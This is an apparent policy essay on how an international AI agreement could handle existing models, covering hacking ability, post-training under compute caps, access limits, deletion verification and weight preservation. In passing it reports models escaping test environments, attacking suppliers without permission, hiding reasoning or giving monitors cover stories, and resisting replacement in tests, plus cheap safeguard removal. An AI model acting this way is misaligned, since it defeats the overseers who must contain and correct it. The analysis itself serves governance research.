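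People can use open-weight models without a company controlling their access. When the institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model sometimes refused requests but complied when asked again, according to The Decoder. Such models are also cheap to run. One attempt at a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

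In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and the gap has since narrowed. If the gap is now 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027. The institute warns that the trend may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If an agreement stopped large training runs before then, only a few companies would have models this good at hacking, and those models would stay under the companies' safeguards, provided nobody stole the weights.

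### Doing AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents contribute to its own research. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

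As a rough calculation, if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 54% as long, so research would go about 1.85 times as fast. The real gain in October was probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, they have to check the results, and experiments also need chips. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's September figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that the company's computing capacity grew at the same time as its number of experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development. It also says that top researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, so the company evidently values them highly.

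These figures make the August 2025 judgement hard to defend for the strongest current models. They also weaken the draft's ban on research into better AI algorithms, which inspectors would enforce partly by interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this could work because few people have the necessary skills, perhaps 5,000 at the leading AI companies. If existing models can do a third to a half of researchers' day-to-day tasks, a secret project needs fewer people, and so has fewer who might reveal it. The project could run its models on a cluster too small to require registration under the draft, although it would need more chips for its experiments.

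### Models that nobody outside has tested

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

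Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But public events also support their concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In simulations in September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

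A model that breaks out during a routine task could do harm even if its user is a well-meaning scientist or it has no customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Under a rule that exempted every existing model, the companies could keep using theirs internally for anything except large training runs.

### How a model improves after the cut-off date

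Existing models can become more capable after an agreement enters into force. An owner can train a model a little further, or improve it without changing its weights by writing better prompts, connecting it to tools or letting it work for longer.

Post-training can have a large effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is an unusually clear example because the company published the details. DeepSeek took a base model that had learned only to predict text, had it try maths and coding problems with answers that a computer could check, and adjusted the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. The model's score on a hard American maths competition rose from 16% to over 70%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 87% with no further training.

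Better prompts are the easiest way to improve an existing model. In 2022 researchers found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on school maths problems from 10% to 41%. Developers have since trained their models to reason this way without such a prompt, so simple changes to the prompt now achieve less.

Tools let a model act on its answers. In 2024 a team at Princeton gave GPT-4 commands for searching and editing code, with a program that ran each command and returned the result. With no change to its weights, the model fixed 12.5% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 1.3% when it had to write a correction in one go from files that a search program had picked out.

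Models do better on long tasks with more inference computing, which is available to anyone willing to pay for the tokens. The institute's researchers reported that in *The Last Ones*, their earlier 32-step network simulation, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens let it complete up to 59% more steps. They saw no sign of a plateau.

An attacker can also simply try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

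1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

According to the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 83% in five attempts and 97% in ten. Real defenders might notice the early failures, and repeated attempts don't help if there is a step the model can never do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That increase could easily be luck, but the later version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. An agreement that exempted "Mythos Preview" by name would need to specify the version.

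In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues compared such gains by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase, though often only on certain tasks. The techniques usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By these estimates, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be improved to perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on some tasks, without a forbidden training run.

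The MIRI draft only partly deals with this. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights. Its commentary says the research ban should cover better algorithms for inference, but people can write prompts and connect tools on a laptop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would threaten the whole agreement, perhaps with little warning.

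### What 10^23 FLOP can buy

The draft caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.1% of the computation used to train a 10^26 FLOP model. However, even a small amount of post-training can be useful.

Take a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At six operations per weight for each token, the cap allows

10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 41 billion tokens

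That is several times the length of the English Wikipedia, and more than enough to teach the model a specialist field. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the text it learns from, which adds about two operations per weight for each token. If each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens, the cap allows roughly three million attempts. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they could make several times as many attempts under the same cap.

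Three published examples show where the cap falls:

| Post-training | Approximate FLOP | Compared with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1, a 32-billion-weight model taught with 1,000 worked examples (2025) | 10^19 | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) | 4 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 40–150% |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2,500 times |

The R1-Zero estimate comes from DeepSeek's statement that it used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, and the range assumes the chips ran at 10 to 40% of their rated speed. The Grok 4 figure is about half of the model's estimated total compute, because xAI indicated that it had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the first training run.

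The cap would stop a run like Grok 4's, which was far over the limit. It might or might not have stopped R1-Zero, one of the most important advances of its year. It would not have stopped s1, whose developers trained it on reasoning copied from a stronger model. That training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised its score on the same maths competition from 27% to 50%. A developer can do this with any model if a better one is available to learn from, though it mostly helps weaker models catch up.

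How much a model could improve under the cap therefore depends on the model. A frontier model already trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning would probably gain little general ability from another 10^23 FLOP, an increase of only 0.04%, but a base model with little post-training could gain a great deal. Any model could improve in a narrow field, including dangerous ones such as finding flaws in software. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes even less compute. In 2023 researchers did this to the largest version of Llama 2 for under $200.

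The cap is also harder to enforce than the draft's ceiling on new models. Sixteen undeclared H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, but would need two years to reach the ceiling. Their limited memory would restrict them to smaller models, or to methods that train a small add-on and leave most of the weights unchanged.

A lower cap wouldn't solve this. To block a project like s1, it would have to be below 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about seven hours. A cap that low would also prevent a hospital or a law firm from adapting a model to its own documents. The higher cap is still worth having because it prevents the large reinforcement learning runs behind much of the recent progress. But negotiators should assume that existing models will get somewhat better under it, and allow for that when judging whether they are safe.

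### Keeping every existing model in use

The MIRI draft's rule is the simplest. Nobody has to define a dangerous model, and the rule treats open and closed models alike.

Keeping existing models running helps people defend against cyberattacks. If the best models stop improving, the number of flaws that existing models can find in a given piece of software is limited, and its maker can use the same models to find and repair them first. Withdrawing the best closed models would deprive software companies and hospitals of them, while criminals would keep any models they had already downloaded. This argument is weaker for equipment that nobody updates, and it doesn't apply to biological weapons, where no quick repair exists.

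How much people would lose if models were switched off depends a lot on which ones. Much medical AI is small and specialised. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, software of this kind reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44% and found at least as many cancers. AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, took well under 10^22 FLOP to train. Any of the rules discussed here could exempt such models, and the MIRI draft allows exceptions for training new medical ones. An earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would have required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for each exception.

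Older general models are useful too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers who received an assistant based on GPT-3, a model from 2020. The workers resolved around 15% more problems an hour. Withdrawing only the most advanced models would preserve benefits like this.

The newest models can do things that older ones can't, especially in programming and science. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, using an unreleased version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. If such models could do for medicine what they have done for mathematics, switching them off would lead to deaths they could have helped prevent, though nobody can say how many. The loss would grow with every year the agreement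 lasts, and it has to be weighed against risks that are just as hard to measure.

### Keeping only released models

An agreement could instead exempt models that were on public sale or open to download before the cut-off date. Owners would have to stop using their other models, but hardly anyone outside the companies depends on those. Outsiders have had a chance to test the released models, and months of public use give some evidence of how they behave. Release dates are also public, so inspectors wouldn't have to trust a company's records of when training finished.

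But whether a model has been released is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A rule that allowed only released models to keep running would leave GPT-6.2 Astra on, though it meets OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. The rule would switch off Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model described in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic called it an exploratory version, and its improvement over earlier models was smaller than the jump to Mythos.

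Companies also hold models back out of caution, so the rule would penalise them for being careful and give them a reason to release models they have doubts about before the date. "Released" also needs a definition, since companies offer some models only to selected customers.

### Drawing a line at a level of ability

A rule based on what a model can do would address the danger directly. An agreement could, for example, exempt models below OpenAI's "Critical" level and require owners to stop running those above it. Most people would keep the services they use, and unreleased models would have to pass the same tests as released ones.

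Choosing the test is difficult. Astra would fail, based on Zero Energy, if the limit were the ability to break into a hardened network, but it would be allowed if the limit were solving an Elite challenge from Irregular. The result also depends on the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and the developer that knows best how to get the most out of a model has a strong incentive not to try. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story, so a low score might not reflect what a model can do.

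Tests also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in sixteen months, and newer models have exceeded the trend. A freeze on training would make testing easier, because testers would no longer have to keep up with new models. They could set a generous budget, let rival laboratories try to get the best performance from each model, and repeat the tests every year to catch gains from better prompts and tools.

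### Limiting the strongest models to vetted users

The parties could also keep the strongest models running but restrict who may use them. Companies already do this. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it at first limited the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Under an agreement, vetted users might include security teams, hospitals and university laboratories. Mathematicians could still use the models to prove theorems, as could software companies looking for flaws in their own code.

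Monitoring would be easier too. Inspectors could check a list of a few thousand organisations and their usage logs, which is much less intrusive than examining what a billion people ask a chatbot. A smaller service also needs fewer chips, so inspectors would have fewer to watch.

Vetting doesn't stop a model from misbehaving by itself, which worries many of the people Mills spoke to. To guard against that, the parties would have to require containment, such as isolated computers and monitors that can stop the model. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. If the companies with the most experience are still revising their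 safeguards, the parties shouldn't assume that today's are good enough.

Restricting access to vetted users also concentrates power. Those users would have abilities that their competitors and most governments lacked, and whoever ran the vetting would decide who got them. American companies control most of the leading closed models, so China would be unlikely to accept a list drawn up by the US government. A joint body could approve users under published criteria and reserve places for researchers in countries that have no frontier developer.

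A combination of these rules looks better than any one of them. Models below a tested level of ability could stay in general use. Stronger ones could go to vetted users if the owners showed they could contain the models, and unreleased models would stay off until outsiders had tested them. This would cost far less than a general shutdown, but it would work only for models whose weights the developer still controls. If tests showed that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

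## Whether existing models can be withdrawn or deleted

If tests showed that a closed model was too dangerous to keep running, an agreement could require its developer to retire it. That could mean ending public access, ending the developer's own use too, locking the weights away, or deleting every copy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it ended access to the older GPT-4o, then quickly restored it after a public outcry, as Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation*. OpenAI could do this because it still had the weights.

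| Act | What an inspector could verify | How quickly the owner could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending public access | That no known service offers the model | Hours or days |
| Ending internal use | That monitored chips run only approved models | Hours or days |
| Locking the weights away | That one copy is genuine and nobody has opened its seal | Hours, unless other parties hold part of the key |
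| Deleting every copy | That the machines tested hold no copy | As long as it takes to train the model again, if no copy survives |

### Ending access and use

Inspectors can check whether the public can still use a model largely from outside, by signing up as customers. They would need to try the cloud companies that host the model as well as the developer's own service, and watch for the same model under a new name.

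A model's answers can help to identify it. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from Meta's published Llama weights, and found that 11 were running something measurably different. Inspectors could use the same kind of test to find withdrawn models still in use. They would save a model's answers to a few thousand prompts before its withdrawal, then look for services whose answers matched. A developer could probably defeat the test by training the model a little further, so it would mainly catch models that had only been renamed.

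To check that a developer has stopped using a model internally, inspectors need to know what the developer's chips are running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a 2026 paper, proposes attaching a device to every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The devices would record hashes, or fingerprints, of all the traffic, and the inspecting government would receive these instead of the data itself. The government would later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to supply the original data to a secure facility that checks it against them.

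*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a larger system built around such devices. The system could enforce a list of approved models, including models that a company uses only internally. Computers in a sealed room would rerun a sample of the recorded work with the approved model and compare the answers. If the operator had secretly used a retired model, the answers shouldn't match.

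Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It would use existing types of components and work with chips that are already installed. But the design is a working draft, and several parts still need to be engineered and tested by people trying to break them. A hardware fault could also cause a mismatch, so the parties would need to agree on how to tell faults from cheating.

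The system covers only data centres that inspectors know about. A developer could still run a retired trillion-weight model on 13 hidden H100s. It would have more trouble hiding a model that thousands of employees use every day, because any of them could report it.

### Proving that a machine is empty

When someone deletes a file, the computer often marks the space as free and leaves the data there. An inspector who wants proof of erasure can have the operator overwrite the whole memory with data that can't be compressed. If the machine can then produce any part of that data on demand, it has no room left for a model.

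samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests of this method by the engineering company Amodo Design. The inspector sends the machine a short starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The machine has about a millisecond to answer each time, which is long enough to look up a stored value but too short to calculate it again. In the tests, the processor could perform about 41,000 steps of the calculation in a millisecond, so the designers used values that take at least 65,536 steps to rebuild.

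A one-terabyte model hidden in 15 terabytes of storage would take up about 6.7% of the space. A hundred random requests would have a 99.9% chance of exposing it.

The erasure itself takes longer. Based on tests on H200 chips, samdorey estimates that erasing the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Also erasing 15 terabytes of disks could raise this to more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed sharply once its fast cache was full. An operator in a hurry could shred the disks instead, since they cost little compared with the chips.

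All connected machines have to be erased at the same time, or the operator could move the model from one to another. Network switches have memory too. Each machine also needs a little unerased space for its operating system, and samdorey expects to keep this space below one gibibyte. A thousand machines that each hid nearly that much could together hold most of a one-terabyte model.

Another weakness is that a machine might fetch the right answer from another server. Cankaya notes that reading local memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds and reading from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, but knows of no demonstration that an inspector can detect the difference over a data-centre network. Disconnecting each machine from the others before testing it would be safer.

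### Why no test covers every copy

A perfect erasure test shows that the tested machines are empty. It can't show that nobody has the model on a drive somewhere else.

Even an honest developer would have to find many copies. If a model needs two eight-chip servers, a service running on 100,000 H100s has about 6,000 copies in chip memory. Cutting the power erases those copies, but not the ones on the disks they were loaded from, which are probably backed up. Cloud companies and outside testers may have further copies. The developer may also have kept intermediate versions from training and compressed versions that are cheaper to run.

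Searching for a model's hash would find only exact copies. Changing one weight out of a trillion gives the file a completely different hash and has almost no effect on the model's behaviour. An encrypted copy looks like random data, so inspectors couldn't recognise it even if they had the drive.

The best evidence that a model has been completely deleted is a record showing that its weights never left a secure place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. If the outgoing connection carried only one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take three months to leak out. A developer that had kept a model behind such a connection since the first day of training could erase the data in that one building and make a convincing case that the model was gone.

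Developers copied existing models between data centres for months or years without foreign inspectors watching, so inspectors would have to rely on access logs and interviews with staff to trace the copies. Inspectors could verify deletion much better for models trained under the agreement's rules. They would still need to track their own copies of these newer models, because under the MIRI draft the Technical Body can ask for the weights of any model whose training it monitors.

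Deleting a frontier model achieves little if the developer has kept the data and code and can train it again, so deletion is useful only if inspectors can also prevent large training runs. A deletion order would have to cover smaller models trained on the original model's answers too, since these may retain some of its abilities.

### Models that anyone can download

Meta said in April 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models 1.2 billion times. That September, Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and over 170,000 modified versions made by other people. The totals must be higher now.

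Download counts overstate the number of people who have a model, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. Even if only one in 10,000 of those Qwen downloads left a lasting copy, there would be 60,000 copies, with no list of who has them.

Businesses also depend on these models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the developer cannot turn it off.

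Developers have tried to withdraw released models and failed. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, then removed it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it, and they put copies back online. Sharing weights privately isn't much safer. In early 2023 Meta gave the first Llama weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper about protecting personal data in trained models, treats weights as impossible to withdraw once the developer publishes them or shares them with a known partner, and concludes that any protection has to come before release.

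For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict only large modifications of existing models, not their use. That makes sense for models that fit on a few chips, though people could still make small changes, such as removing a model's safeguards.

An order to withdraw an open-weight model would still have some effect. Websites that host models could take it down, and cloud companies could stop offering it. Most businesses would switch to a legal model. The withdrawn model would become less convenient for unskilled criminals, who often need someone else to run it for them, but a skilled group with its own copy would hardly be affected. Future chips might be designed to block banned models, but that wouldn't change the chips people already own.

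Such an order would therefore take the model away mainly from law-abiding users. That may be worth doing if the model is very dangerous and people rarely use it for anything important.

### Deletion ordered by regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to delete models they built from improperly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used this remedy in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

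The best-known case concerns Everalbum, which developed the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the app had turned on face recognition by default for most users after the company had said it would ask them first. Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement, which the FTC finalised in 2021, required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos.

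Everalbum also had to give the FTC a compliance report and sworn statements confirming the deletion. The FTC agreed to publish the report after removing trade secrets, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Sworn statements work reasonably well for an ordinary company, because an executive who lies risks prosecution and any employee could expose the lie. They would work less well if the company's own government wanted it to keep a copy.

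The second case is weaker evidence that deletion works. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected personal information from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. The FTC announced that a March 2022 court order required the companies to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC hadn't alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithms on the data. The companies may therefore have had no algorithms to destroy.

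The FTC ordered deletion again in December 2023, in a case about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The order also required Rite Aid to tell other companies to delete what they had made from its images. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for cloud hosts and business partners. But the FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. Law360 reports that in 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he didn't rule them out.

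Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that copyright law also lets American courts order the destruction of infringing material. Courts could in principle apply this power to a model, but have been cautious so far. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors and to destroy its pirated book files, but it kept its models.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor, argues that courts and agencies should order deletion only when it is proportionate, considering how culpable the company was, how the harm of deletion compares with the harm of leaving the model alone, and whether a more limited remedy would work. By that standard, deleting models under an AI agreement is harder to justify than deletion in the FTC's cases, because training the models was legal at the time. The danger alone would have to justify deletion, and negotiators would first have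 to explain why sealing the weights wasn't enough.

### The smallpox stocks

The smallpox virus is a useful comparison because governments have spent decades deciding whether to destroy the last known samples. In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories reported keeping the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Most laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by 1984 the only official stocks were in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to a laboratory in Siberia.

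A WHO committee recommended destroying both remaining collections of smallpox virus in 1986. The planned date moved from the end of 1993 to June 1995, then to June 1999, then to 2002 at the latest. In 2002 WHO's members postponed the destruction again without choosing a new date, and both collections still exist.

One reason for the delay was that researchers wanted live virus to test drugs and vaccines in case the disease returned. In 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating it. Distrust also contributed. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced tonnes of smallpox for weapons. Moscow held one of the two approved collections for part of that time.

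An AI company could forget an old backup of a model as easily as the US government forgot some of its smallpox. For thirty years American officials told the world, apparently in good faith, that the country's only stock was in Atlanta. Then in July 2014 a government scientist clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, at least two of which still held live virus.

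Like smallpox, model weights can be reproduced from a small sample, and researchers can learn from what they keep. But the virus needs a freezer, and working with it takes a specialised laboratory and training, while weights fit on a drive at room temperature and take no skill to copy. Officials lost track of six vials of smallpox for decades despite having every reason to be careful, so an inspector has little chance of finding every copy of a file that someone wants to hide.

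Smallpox is harder to control in other ways. One infected person could start an epidemic, while a copy of a model can't do anything without chips to run it. The virus may also be easier to recreate. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a close relative, from DNA ordered by post for about $100,000. Destroying the two smallpox collections would therefore no longer be enough to prevent people from ever obtaining the virus again. Retraining a frontier model takes thousands of chips and probably hundreds of millions of dollars, so deleting its weights could achieve more, if the developer deleted every copy.

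### Keeping retired weights under seal

An agreement that required developers to delete models would conflict with a promise Anthropic has already made. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company will keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the promise went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies.

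Anthropic gives four reasons for promising to preserve model weights. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement in fictional test scenarios where it had no other way to object, so a promise to keep its weights might make a model less likely to resist. Finally, and most speculatively, models might have interests that matter morally. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on this last reason, calls the promise a good precedent but doubts that storing the weights does much for a model directly.

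Haggstrom takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously but rejects the argument about resistance. If people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, he writes, they shouldn't have built and released that AI. This is a fair criticism of how a company got into that position, but negotiators would be dealing with models that already exist.

Research and evidence are stronger reasons for an agreement to keep weights. Safety researchers could study how a dangerous model came to behave as it did and test whether their methods would have detected the danger. If inspectors suspected that a company was secretly using a retired model, they could compare its output with the sealed original. Courts might also need the weights as evidence. In 2025 a judge hearing copyright cases against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat records it would normally have deleted, because they might be relevant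 to the cases.

A training limit could make deletion permanent. If training above 10^24 FLOP is banned, nobody can lawfully recreate a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Governments couldn't get the model back if they later found a safe use for it or decided they had overestimated its danger.

The main argument for deletion is that someone might steal or reuse the weights. Haggstrom imagines a company discovering, after release, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because a thief could take them, or the model or a related one could copy them to outside computers. The owner's government could also leave the agreement, load the sealed weights onto its chips and run the model the same day, with no training run for other governments to notice.

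Better storage could reduce the risk of theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a building for running models under very strong protection, including hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND says such a site could use existing technology. The site's limited connectivity and fixed software make it impractical for most commercial services, but those limits would matter much less to a few researchers studying a retired model.

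To stop the owner from reopening the vault alone, the parties could encrypt the weights and split the key. Suppose the key is a long string of ones and zeros, *K*. Inspectors generate two random strings of the same length, *A* and *B*, and calculate a third:

*C* = *K* ⊕ *A* ⊕ *B*

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the strings digit by digit and writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. Combining all three pieces in the same way gives back *K*, but nobody can learn anything about *K* from only two of them. The United States could hold *A*, China *B* and a third country *C*, so nobody could decrypt the weights unless all three agreed. Each country could also make this copy permanently unreadable by destroying its piece. The parties might prefer a scheme that needs only two of the three pieces, which protects against accidental loss but would let two governments decrypt the weights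 without the third.

A reader who commented on Haggstrom's essay suggested storing a dangerous model offline for researchers, with a fixed date for permanent deletion. Such a date can easily slip, as it did for the smallpox stocks, because meeting the 1999 deadline still required a further decision from WHO's members, who chose to postpone. If unlocking the weights required all three pieces of a key, any holder could destroy its piece when the date arrived, so keeping the weights, rather than deleting them, would require continued agreement.

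A split key protects only the copy in the vault. The developer would have to encrypt the weights while inspectors watched and erase its other copies, and inspectors could never be certain that it had erased them all. The method would therefore work best for unreleased models, which are probably on the fewest machines.

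## The cut-off date, the rush before it and the cost

Companies and governments would start reacting to an agreement as soon as they expected one, so its rule for existing chips and models would influence how many existed when it took effect.

### Finishing before the deadline

Suppose an agreement exempts existing models and caps new ones at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and a developer with a million H100s learns that it will take effect in six months. At the speed the draft assumes, the developer could first do this much training:

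10^6 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10^7 seconds = 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP

That is about 30 times the estimate for Grok 4, and 16,000 times the most a newcomer could lawfully use afterwards. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, newcomers would need almost nine years to match the rushed model and under six to match Grok 4. If the draft's ban on algorithm research held, they might never catch up.

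AI companies are already racing, so a deadline might not make them go much faster. But they use much of their computing capacity to serve customers and run experiments, and a company with a deadline could move much of that capacity into one last training run. It could also put off safety tests, because under the draft a model only has to exist on the cut-off date. A shortage of good training data might limit what the extra computation achieved.

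### Stockpiling and scattering chips

If chips made before the cut-off date are exempt, buyers will want to get as many as they can by then. Even without speeding up, manufacturers would add about 13 million H100-equivalents in six months. A rule that cuts every party's holdings by the same percentage creates a similar incentive, since a party that starts with more chips ends up with more.

If owners have to surrender their chips, they have a reason to scatter them instead. The MIRI draft's rules against splitting up clusters and selling chips to countries outside the agreement apply only once the agreement enters into force. Until then, a company could lawfully sell its servers to friendly buyers in pairs small enough to stay off the register, or ship them to a country that wasn't planning to join.

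### The tanks beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union did something similar with tanks. In 1989 and 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. A country over its limits had to destroy or convert the excess. The treaty set no limits east of the Urals.

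Between January 1989 and the signing of the treaty on 19 November 1990, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals. The Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives these figures and adds that units in the east received 20,800 of the weapons and most of the rest went into storage. The transfers were legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy most of these weapons if it had left them in place.

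Avoiding destruction was only one of the Soviet Union's motives. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) notes that Moscow was also making its own cuts and withdrawing troops from eastern Europe. Still, American officials told the committee in 1990 to expect the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the treaty required it to destroy about 23,000.

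The choice of date greatly affected how many tanks the Soviet Union had to give up. It could keep 13,150 in the treaty area. It had 41,580 there in July 1988 and declared 20,694 in November 1990, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. It would have had to get rid of about 28,400 tanks if the negotiators had counted from 1988, rather than about 7,500 counting from the signing in 1990. Between those dates, it had destroyed, converted or exported more than 4,000 tanks, but most of the others it had removed from the area were intact in Asia.

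The 22 signatories exchanged detailed figures on 18 November, one day before they signed. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 Soviet items seemed to be missing, but by January US intelligence had lowered the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. The Soviet foreign minister had already described the transfers in a letter to Washington in October.

A separate, longer dispute arose after the Soviet Union reassigned three army divisions to its naval infantry and claimed that the treaty didn't cover weapons held by naval infantry, coastal defence and certain other forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* reports that almost 5,500 items went uncounted and that all 21 other signatories rejected the claim. When the Soviet defence minister refused to back down, the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that the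 United States would accept his position "over my dead body!" In February 1991 the US government announced that it would not send the treaty to the Senate.

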